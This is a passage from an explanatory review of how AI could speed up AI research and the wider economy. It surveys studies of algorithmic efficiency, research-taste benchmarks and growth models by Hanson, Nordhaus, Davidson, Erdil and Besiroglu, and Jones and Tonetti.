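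That older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time. Unlike the other changes, replacing it with the transformer brought a gain that grew with the size of the training run. A modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the advantage at about 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017.

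One other change mattered more in larger runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a growing computation budget between a bigger model and more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that this rule gave too little to text, which reduced efficiency slightly in small runs and more in large ones. The table gives the estimated gains for a 2023 training run in doublings, because gains multiply.

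| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes reviewed | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The total falls short of the 22,000-fold gain others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could account for the difference. The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the fitted curves start at runs about a million times smaller than those of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the crucial difference between the two curves by 25 percent, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain. A bigger worry is that developers spent years learning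 how to train large transformers but not large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study also leaves out everything after 2023, including training models to reason at length.

The transformer also built on earlier work. Its central component, attention, lets a network weigh every word in a passage against the others, and translation systems had used it alongside LSTMs since 2014.

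### Trends built on one or two events

If most of the gain over these 11 years came from two events, a forecast that extends the average yearly gain rests on only two observations, though it treats the period as many independent ones. In the random-arrival model of the previous section, two events in 11 years are compatible with an average wait between such events of 18 months to 45 years. If only the transformer counts, the range is two years to more than 400.

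The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each word. If developers train them in ever larger runs, their advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so by that comparison there is no progress. If research effort triples every year, the implied returns to research are 0.44 when the baseline is the LSTM and zero when it is the ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with current models indicates whether researchers are still finding improvements.

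Small laboratories gained much less from better algorithms. For training runs a million times smaller than those of 2023, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, which is less than the 32-fold gain that chips make in a decade if they double every two years. A shortage of chips could also hide new inventions. The modern transformer clearly beat the LSTM even in small tests, but Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some methods do worse in small experiments and better in large ones. Even a million AI researchers could all wrongly reject such a method if each had only a few chips.

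### How a success narrows the field

Although AI research grew enormously over these years, most of the progress came from one or two inventions. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues argue that this happened because researchers crowd around each breakthrough and neglect ideas that might have led to the next. Neural networks themselves were a minority interest for decades after most of the field gave up on them.

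Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how concentrated the keywords were with a Gini coefficient, which is zero if all keywords are equally common and approaches one if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Part of the rise may reflect the growth of AI, whose share of computer science papers went from 40 to over 55 percent. When one subject makes up more of a discipline, keywords become more concentrated even if researchers in that subject work on as wide a range of topics as before.

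Researchers also changed fields, and AI gained more of them than it lost in every year of the study. Of about 919,000 moves between AI, computer systems and theory, 54 percent ended in AI. That percentage is weaker evidence of a shift than the yearly gains, because half of all moves would end in AI if people only moved into AI and back out again.

The claim about exhaustion rests on the S-curves described in the previous section, in which the number of active ideas fell more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet. Lu and colleagues counted every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun was considered established once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and was no longer counted as active after failing that test for three years. This method misses new ideas with old names and counts new names for old methods as new ideas. For example, it would not have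 registered the new meaning of "attention", because the word was an ordinary English noun long before the transformer. The results still held when Lu and colleagues counted phrases instead of single nouns, which should catch some of these cases.

The curves are weaker evidence. Each has six adjustable parameters, and there are only about six yearly observations between AlexNet and the transformer, so a curve could have closely fitted almost any rise and fall. However, Lu and colleagues found the same cycle in structural biology, both after a new kind of electron microscopy and after AlphaFold.

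If they are right, the models of breakthroughs should count only the people who look outside the current paradigm. Suppose a field triples in size while the share of its researchers who explore alternatives falls from 30 to 5 percent. The number exploring alternatives halves, so breakthroughs become rarer even though the field has grown. There is no sign of this yet in AI, where Lu and colleagues date the three breakthroughs to 2012, 2017 and 2022, five years apart.

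Automated research could reduce the crowding or make it worse. A company can assign a tenth of its automated researchers to unpopular ideas, which nobody can do with a whole profession. But copies of one model might all pick the same unpopular ideas.

### Effort and invention

Anthropic argued in 2026 that much of the progress at the frontier comes from work that AI can automate. The history of the transformer partly supports this. Getting its 352-fold advantage required training a very large model, and reaching that scale took years of work on chips, data and code. AI can now do a growing part of such work. But judging by the measured curves, the same effort spent on LSTMs would have achieved far less, so the progress also required someone to change the design.

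AI that never invents a paradigm could still bring the next one sooner. Suppose researchers spend four fifths of their time building and testing new approaches. If AI did this work instantly, they could try five times as many. To speed up the search further, AI would have to help choose which approaches to try, or come up with them itself. Researchers call the judgement needed to choose well "research taste", and Cunningham and colleagues mention AI's lack of it as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck.

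### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research taste. They wrote eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

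Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, had doubled only about every 15 months. AI was therefore reducing the chip time it needed to match the experts much faster than it was improving on their results.

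To see whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of their final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings
- Composed: a new combination of published parts
- Modified: at least one published part with a changed structure
- Invented: at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as Invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. None of the human submissions did either; 72 percent were Composed, 20 percent Tuned and 8 percent Modified. The test therefore gives no evidence that people have an inventive ability that AI lacks, but with so few experts it can't rule out a difference. Even if one expert submission in ten were a real invention, there would be about an 8 percent chance of seeing none among 24.

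The classes also don't correspond neatly to paradigm change. The AI model that did the sorting might have put the transformer under Modified, since it was largely a rearrangement of attention and other known parts. But a combination of known parts can start a new paradigm if it works well enough, though it would have been remarkable for anyone to find one like that in 40 hours on a single chip.

Every problem in the test came with a clear score, which a new paradigm may lack at first. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with few problems this could be chance. Models were also worse than people at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable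 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. This raised the model's estimated chance of a singularity driven by better taste alone from 51 to 88 percent, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste in large-scale research improves as fast as it does on their problems, and they think progress could slow if further gains require original ideas.

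### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gave the models problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the earlier step of choosing them, by comparing more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the research that people in the same area pursued. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions that people worked on than at turning those directions into concrete approaches. Using up to 17 times as many agents improved the results, but they levelled off well below the human level. This is evidence against economic models in which a large enough AI workforce can make up for any weakness of its members.

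*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than human researchers but barely distinguishable from guessing, which would give 50 percent.

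Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so they are poor tests of whether AI can originate a paradigm. An agent that proposed the next paradigm today would probably score lower for doing so. In the decades when neural networks were out of favour, an AI that shared the taste of most experts would have advised against them.

### The work of a research group

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

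On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The reuse is weak evidence about whether AI can create new paradigms, because most human research also reuses ideas and the tasks didn't require new ones. Settling for a first attempt looks like a habit that more training might fix. More seriously, the models preferred their own work to better work by people. An AI with this bias might produce a superior approach among many others and fail to choose it.

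### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives much better evidence that AI can be original. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Emmanuel Jeannot notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. AI also disproved the Jacobian conjecture and solved the fluid flow problem, both mentioned earlier. In a smaller case, the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on a question about combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in a few hours, after about 30 rounds of exploration.

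These results are evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people have already thought of. Many human breakthroughs came from bringing a method from one field into another. But people had already posed all of these problems, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. Replacing a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, can mean rejecting the question itself, and proving a known conjecture doesn't test whether AI can do that.

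A change of paradigm in AI might not require a new idea of success, however. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, an established problem with established scores, and their design improved those scores, so others could see that it worked by the standards they already had. In this respect, inventing the transformer was more like solving an open problem in mathematics than like overturning the physics of 1905. The main difference from mathematics is that confirming a design works at scale takes a great many chips, whereas checking a proof by computer takes little computing power.

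### Reinventing relativity, or the transformer

Jeannot proposes the harder test of giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. Jeannot objects that current models recombine what they have learned, while Einstein had to abandon the accepted ideas of space and time. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations by 1904, and Einstein kept them while giving them a new meaning.

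The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text exists from before 1905 than developers use to train a modern model, so a failure might only show that the model was weak.

AI research offers a more practical version. A laboratory could train a model on text from before the transformer's publication in June 2017, give its agents plenty of chips, and ask them for a better language model. Much more text would be available, though less than today's models learn from. The laboratory could measure success directly by checking whether the new design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, as the transformer's does. Any design with such an advantage would count, even if it were not the transformer.

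## How better AI could make the whole economy accelerate

AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so even a software intelligence explosion would raise total output only if AI also did a lot of other work. Robin Hanson was one of the first economists to estimate how fast output might then grow, and he began with the history of growth.

### Three speeds of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. In the 2000 revision, three "modes" of exponential growth fit the data well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it doubles every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every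 one to two and a half weeks.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. A sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson refitted both curves to data ending in 1900, the sum of four predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the next century, and the three-mode curve predicted 22-fold. The actual rise was 37-fold. Hanson preferred the three-mode curve, but it has since overestimated growth, implying about 5.5 percent a year by 2020 when the world economy has grown at closer to 3 percent.

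The date of the next mode is even less certain. The three-mode curve puts it as early as 1976 or as late as 2120, depending on what one assumes the modes have in common. Hanson had only two past speed-ups to learn from, and he wrote in one abstract of the paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The history makes a large acceleration harder to dismiss, but it doesn't identify a cause.

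### An economy with machine workers

A model that Hanson drafted at about the same time supplies a possible cause. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first only help people work. When they become cheap enough, they replace people, and investors can then add workers as fast as they can buy computers. The steady growth rate is

growth of output = (growth of technology + people's share × population growth + computers' share × fall in computer prices) / (1 − other capital's share − computers' share)

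Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous fall of 35 percent a year). He gave other capital a share of 0.5, where an input's share is its exponent in the production function. While people do the work, they have a share of 0.25 and computers have 0.02, so output grows by 4.3 percent a year. When machines take over every job, the computers' share rises to 0.27 because it now includes the people's share. Output then grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

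Most of the acceleration comes from computers getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the fully automated economy would grow by about 4.3 percent a year, no faster than before. Leaving a few jobs to people would slow growth less. If people kept a 5 percent share, perhaps because customers wanted to be served by a person, output would still double every 27 months.

Hanson regarded these figures as conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, growth accelerates without limit once the people's share falls from 0.25 to 0.24. In the basic model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, though people who own capital can still grow richer.

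### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that economic growth had already begun to accelerate. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but he points out that this need not affect growth much. Growth can keep rising only if the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else is above one.

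Consumers' behaviour suggested a value below one. Across 89 kinds of spending in the United States since 1929, people tended to spend a smaller share of their money on things whose prices fell. But a singularity would have to come from production, and Nordhaus used six further tests to look for one there. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the results.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found |
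|---|---|
| Productivity growth would rise | It was slowing |
| Wage growth would rise | It was slowing |
| Capital would grow relative to output | It was slowly falling |
| Capital would become much cheaper | Prices fell slowly, except for computers |
| Capital's share of income would approach 100 percent | It was rising, but would take about 100 years |
| Information would come to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over 100 years |

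In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counted four of the six as moving in the wrong direction. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus published the final version of these tests in 2021, but he circulated a draft in 2015 and revised it in January 2017, and the results predate the wide use of large language models. They are good evidence that no acceleration was under way in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about later decades, because a straight-line projection is a poor forecast of a trend that is supposed to accelerate.

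Nordhaus's own simulation shows why a straight-line projection of capital's share of income can mislead. It holds labour constant, makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, and sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25. If capital grows in step with output and initially receives a third of income, its share rises by only about two thirds of a percentage point in the first year. At that pace it would reach 100 percent after a century. But the share grows by 2 percent a year, so each annual rise is larger than the last, and the equations reach a singularity after 55 years. A capital share that rises by half a point a year is therefore compatible with a singularity well within a century.

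### Machines that build machines

Hanson's automated economy needs falling computer prices because the model assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. Trammell and Korinek drop that assumption and find that full automation can speed up growth even without new ideas.

In the first section's production function, doubling the number of machines raised output by 26 percent because the workforce stayed the same. If machines can do everything that workers do, the equation becomes

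Y = A × K + B × L

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is how much each machine produces, and B is how much each worker produces. If output is measured in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Ten times as many machines build ten times as many new ones, so capital no longer has diminishing returns.

Suppose each machine produces half a machine's worth of output a year, people reinvest 40 percent of that output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by 15 percent a year indefinitely, even without inventions. If new ideas double what each machine produces, growth rises to 35 percent, and a second doubling raises it to 75 percent. If output per machine keeps rising by a steady percentage, growth is double-exponential. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, although their wages need not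 fall.

Consumption may grow more slowly than this. Machines might be able to build other machines while people remain necessary for making consumer goods. If capital's exponent in the production function for those goods is one third and the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year.

Machines also need land and raw materials. In a fully automated economy with a fixed supply of land, steady growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by land's share of income. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today. At a share of 5 percent, technical progress of 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent in an economy where labour is fixed and capital has a share of one third. If land's share were 20 percent, growth would be only 5 percent. And if machines were a poor substitute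 for land, land's share would keep rising and growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that such forecasts are highly sensitive to the exponent on capital. If it is even slightly below one, diminishing returns set in and growth slows unless technology improves. This is correct, but growth can slow very gradually. With an exponent of 0.95 and no new ideas, growth that starts at 30 percent a year is still about 21 percent after the capital stock has grown a thousandfold. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a literal singularity but a much weaker one against several decades of very fast growth.

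Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't depend on rapid progress in AI. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $500,000 a year and never gets cheaper, while a worker earns $50,000 and wages rise by 2 percent a year. After about 116 years, the worker costs more than the machine, and companies start replacing workers with machines. Faster progress in AI would make this happen sooner.

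### Why automating research alone may not be enough

Suppose instead that AI does all research but people remain essential for producing everything else. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more AI researchers. But if the returns to research are about one third, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy, 1 percent more researchers support only a third of a percent more technology. That pays for a third of a percent more researchers, and so on, until technology has risen by half a percent in total. In Trammell and Korinek's calculation, population growth of 1 percent a year then supports technological growth of 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33.

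The economy could grow much faster in the years before it settles at that rate. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly as many as the human researchers employed worldwide, and that capacity has doubled about every ten months. This faster growth might also last long enough for AI to invent machines that can take over production.

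Creative destruction could work against a lasting acceleration. If automated research made inventions arrive ever faster, the profit from each would shrink, because the next one would soon replace it. In some models, this keeps growth from accelerating no matter how cheap research becomes.

### Loops between software, chips and the rest of research

AI labour depends especially on software and chips, where returns to research are much higher than in the economy as a whole. Models that treat all research as one field miss this difference. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models an innovation network, in which progress in one field raises research productivity in others. For example, better software supplies more AI workers to design chips, and better chips run more AI workers to write software. Higher output also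 finances more research, which adds an economic feedback loop to these technological ones.

Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the loops overcomes diminishing returns. To see how the loops add up, we can define AI labour as software efficiency times chip quality times spending on chips, then trace the effects of a 1 percent rise in AI labour.

- If AI does a share a of the research in a field, research effort there rises by a percent. With λ at 1, this supports technology that is a/β percent better at the same growth rate.
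- Better software and better chips increase AI labour directly.
- Progress in all other fields raises output, part of which people invest in more capital. With capital's exponent at one third, each 1 percent of general progress eventually raises output, and spending on chips, by 1.5 percent.
- If AI also does a share a of the work in production, output and spending on chips eventually rise by a percent.

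Growth accelerates if these effects add up to more than the 1 percent at the start:

a(software)/β(software) + a(chips)/β(chips) + 1.5 × a(other research)/β(other research) + a(production) > 1

Without the economic loop, the last two terms disappear. If the human population isn't growing, a sum of exactly one produces steady exponential growth, and with a smaller sum, growth fades.

Reasonable values for β are 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for everything else. They correspond to returns to research of 1, 5 and 0.32, which are within the range of estimates from past growth in each field. Putting them in gives these totals:

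| What AI automates | Total |
|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.0 |
| 20 percent of chip research, nothing else | 1.0 |
| All research other than software and chips, nothing else | 0.5 |
| About 13 percent of all research and production | 1.0 |
| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1.3 |

Fully automated software research is exactly at the threshold for acceleration, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to make the whole economy accelerate. Chips matter most because their β is only 0.2. In the case of 13 percent automation, chip research contributes two thirds of the total. If β for chips were 1, AI would have to do about 29 percent of all work to reach the threshold.

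Computers have done much of the routine work of chip design for decades, yet chips have not improved at an ever-faster rate, which is a reason to suspect that the threshold is higher in practice. The sum above sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, which means that more AI labour always raises research effort in proportion to the share of work AI does, however scarce human labour becomes. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti, discussed in the next section, put much more weight on bottlenecks.

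### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The simulation takes that level of automation as given, so it doesn't predict when AI will be able to do the work. It also relies on estimates of diminishing returns from past human research.

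The condition for explosive growth doesn't determine when the singularity would happen, because it depends on how much AI automates and how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not on how fast technology is improving at the start. If a technology's growth rate rises by 0.3 percent whenever its level rises by 1 percent, it satisfies the condition by the same margin whatever its initial growth rate. But the singularity is about five and a half years away if the technology initially grows by 60 percent a year, and 167 years away if it initially grows by 2 percent a year, as the productivity of a rich country might.

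Building chip factories adds to the delay, so an economy could cross the threshold through chip research without visibly changing for a long time.

Epoch AI's GATE model does attach dates to its results. In GATE, investment buys chips and better software, these let AI automate more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. The model therefore calculates the share of automated tasks, which the condition above takes as an input. But its dates depend on an assumption about how much effective compute is needed to automate each part of the economy. That assumption is harder to check than the returns to research in any one field.

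### Nine objections to explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. At 30 percent, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. The paper gives three arguments that AI able to replace most human labour could cause such growth.

One feedback loop runs from output to research. If AI does all the work, growth accelerates when the returns to research plus the exponents on physical inputs exceed one. With returns of 0.32, the exponents need to total just over 0.68. Growth can therefore accelerate even if physical inputs have substantial diminishing returns, which is a further answer to the knife-edge objection.

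Another argument is that enough AI workers could accelerate growth without any new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing needed to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, reinvesting 20 percent of output would be enough for the economy to grow 30 percent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and society would have to reinvest everything it produces. But computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots.

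The third argument is that even partial automation could cause a large one-off jump in output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, unlimited AI labour on 90 percent of them would raise output 100-fold. Output would grow 58 percent a year if that increase took ten years, but only 14 percent a year if it took 35. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because AI labour would not be unlimited. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

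They then rate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent growth of 30 percent.

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply | Will it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Restrictions would have to be global and last for decades | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | There is room for output to grow about 100-fold | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
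| AI will be too unreliable or hard to control | It would have to keep AI out of a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Past errors in measuring output have been small | Unlikely |
| Research will be too hard | Multiplying AI workers needs no new technology | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human services | Such services are too small a share of the economy | Very unlikely |
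| Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu answer the objection about regulation with a historical example. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out of the country, and England eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu think the military and economic value of AI would make restrictions at least as hard to maintain. They concede that large training runs need so many chips that governments could police them for some time, and that a visible disaster could make governments much more determined to restrict AI.

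Slow automation is one of the objections Erdil and Besiroglu take most seriously. If AI raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12 percent a year. The same increase over 35 years would require growth of 30 percent a year. They think the transition would take at most 30 to 40 years, so growth in the slow case would be close to their threshold.

If each of the nine objections had an independent 10 percent chance of being decisive, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because several depend on the same elasticity of substitution and because very capable AI would help people get around many obstacles at once. They judge that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI learns to do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonable.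 Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, relied on the same loop from capital to output and back to capital, and put the probability at 30 percent.

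## Why weak links may keep growth slow

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI will do nearly all the work people do now. Until then, the tasks left to people could hold back the whole economy. Economists use the term "weak links" for necessary tasks that improve slowly. Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals became brittle in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

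### What infinite software is worth

Suppose each product takes a firm 100 hours of work, two of them on software. If AI made the software instantly, each product would take 98 hours and the firm could make about 2 percent more. Jones applies the same reasoning to the United States, where software is about 2 percent of GDP. An infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

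The exact gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI takes over. For software, the gain is 2 percent if σ is 0.5, 0.9 percent if it is 0.3, and 6 percent if it is 0.75. There is no limit once σ reaches one.

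Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, earns about a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, infinitely productive AI that took over all of this work would raise output by 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, also reports a gain of 19 percent, but for an economy in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, but output would double if σ were 0.5.

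These calculations assume that displaced workers produce nothing and that nobody builds more machines. Suppose instead that cognitive work earns a third of GDP and the displaced workers all move to physical jobs, where they are as productive as the people already there. With σ at 0.3, output in the same production equation rises by 48 percent instead of 19 percent. If the stock of other machines also grows in step with output, output rises to 2.7 times its original level. The small figures are therefore a better guide to the first few years than to the eventual effect.

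Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that σ is low. Chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. We would expect such a fall if the elasticity σ were below one. But the share would rise again if AI took over new tasks faster than computing got cheaper.

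### What machines contributed to past growth

To find out how much automation has mattered, Jones and Tonetti divide production into tasks, each done by people or by machines. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes the cheaper option. At that moment both cost the same, say $100, so the firm saves nothing at first and gains only as machines improve. If machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, the task costs about $70 ten years later, compared with $100 if the firm had kept using people.

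Their equation for productivity growth is

productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at individual tasks and anything else that raises productivity. Jones and Tonetti changed the numbers between drafts before releasing the paper through the NBER in November 2026. In the March draft, productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and the baseline contributed about −0.1 points of that. The other 1.3 points or so came from machines, which received 35 percent of income and improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

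No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did a third of all tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over next use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking or recognising a face, are often hard for machines. If machines take over tasks that need many workers, those workers can concentrate on the remaining tasks. In the accounting, this explains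 nearly all the growth in output per worker, so little of it is attributed to people getting better at their tasks. If machines had instead taken over tasks that needed few workers, people would have to have improved more, and the machines' lead would be smaller.

The result is even more sensitive to the automation rate. If Deep Research overstated that rate by a factor of two, the machines' measured lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The accounting therefore depends heavily on a language model's judgement of what machines could do in the 1950s.

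Jones and Tonetti calculate that productivity would have grown at least 87 percent more slowly if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. On either figure, making machines better at their existing tasks contributes much less to growth than extending them to new ones. Enormous progress by AI in programming and mathematics could therefore leave total output growing slowly.

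### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which better machines take over tasks in both production and research, the extra output pays for more research, and new ideas improve the machines further. They set the returns to research at one third, in line with Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy.

If machines keep gaining on people at the historical rate, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are then 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. Jones's slides from May 2026 show a slightly faster acceleration, with growth rising to 2.3, then 2.6, then 3 percent.

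The fastest scenario is "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the May slides, growth rises from 4.7 percent to 7.3 and then 13 percent. The blog Bayesian Investor dates the last figure to 2040. In the March draft, growth was still just under 10 percent in 2040, and income became infinite shortly before 2060 if machines could eventually do every task. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". The dates are only illustrative, because the scenario starts with growth at more than twice the actual American rate.

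Whether growth explodes in the model depends on the strength of the loop from automation to ideas and back. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

strength = (improvement of people + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the strength exceeds one. For private business, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, x is 1.7, σ is 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent, which gives a strength of 0.98. The full calculation gives 0.95. In the fastest scenario, the strength is about 2.

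Because 0.95 is close to one, small changes in the inputs have large effects. If x were 1.8 instead of 1.7, the approximation would give 1.02. If σ were 0.5, it would give 1.3, enough for an explosion even at the historical pace of automation. Even with a strength of 0.95, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year, but this takes so long that people alive now would see little of the faster growth.

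The distant future also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Growth explodes if they can, but if people must always do 3 percent of tasks, it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slower scenario, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so for that long nobody could tell from growth statistics which one is coming. The curve for how hard the remaining tasks are to automate is fitted to only four dates between 1950 and 2023 and then extended to tasks that no machine has ever done.

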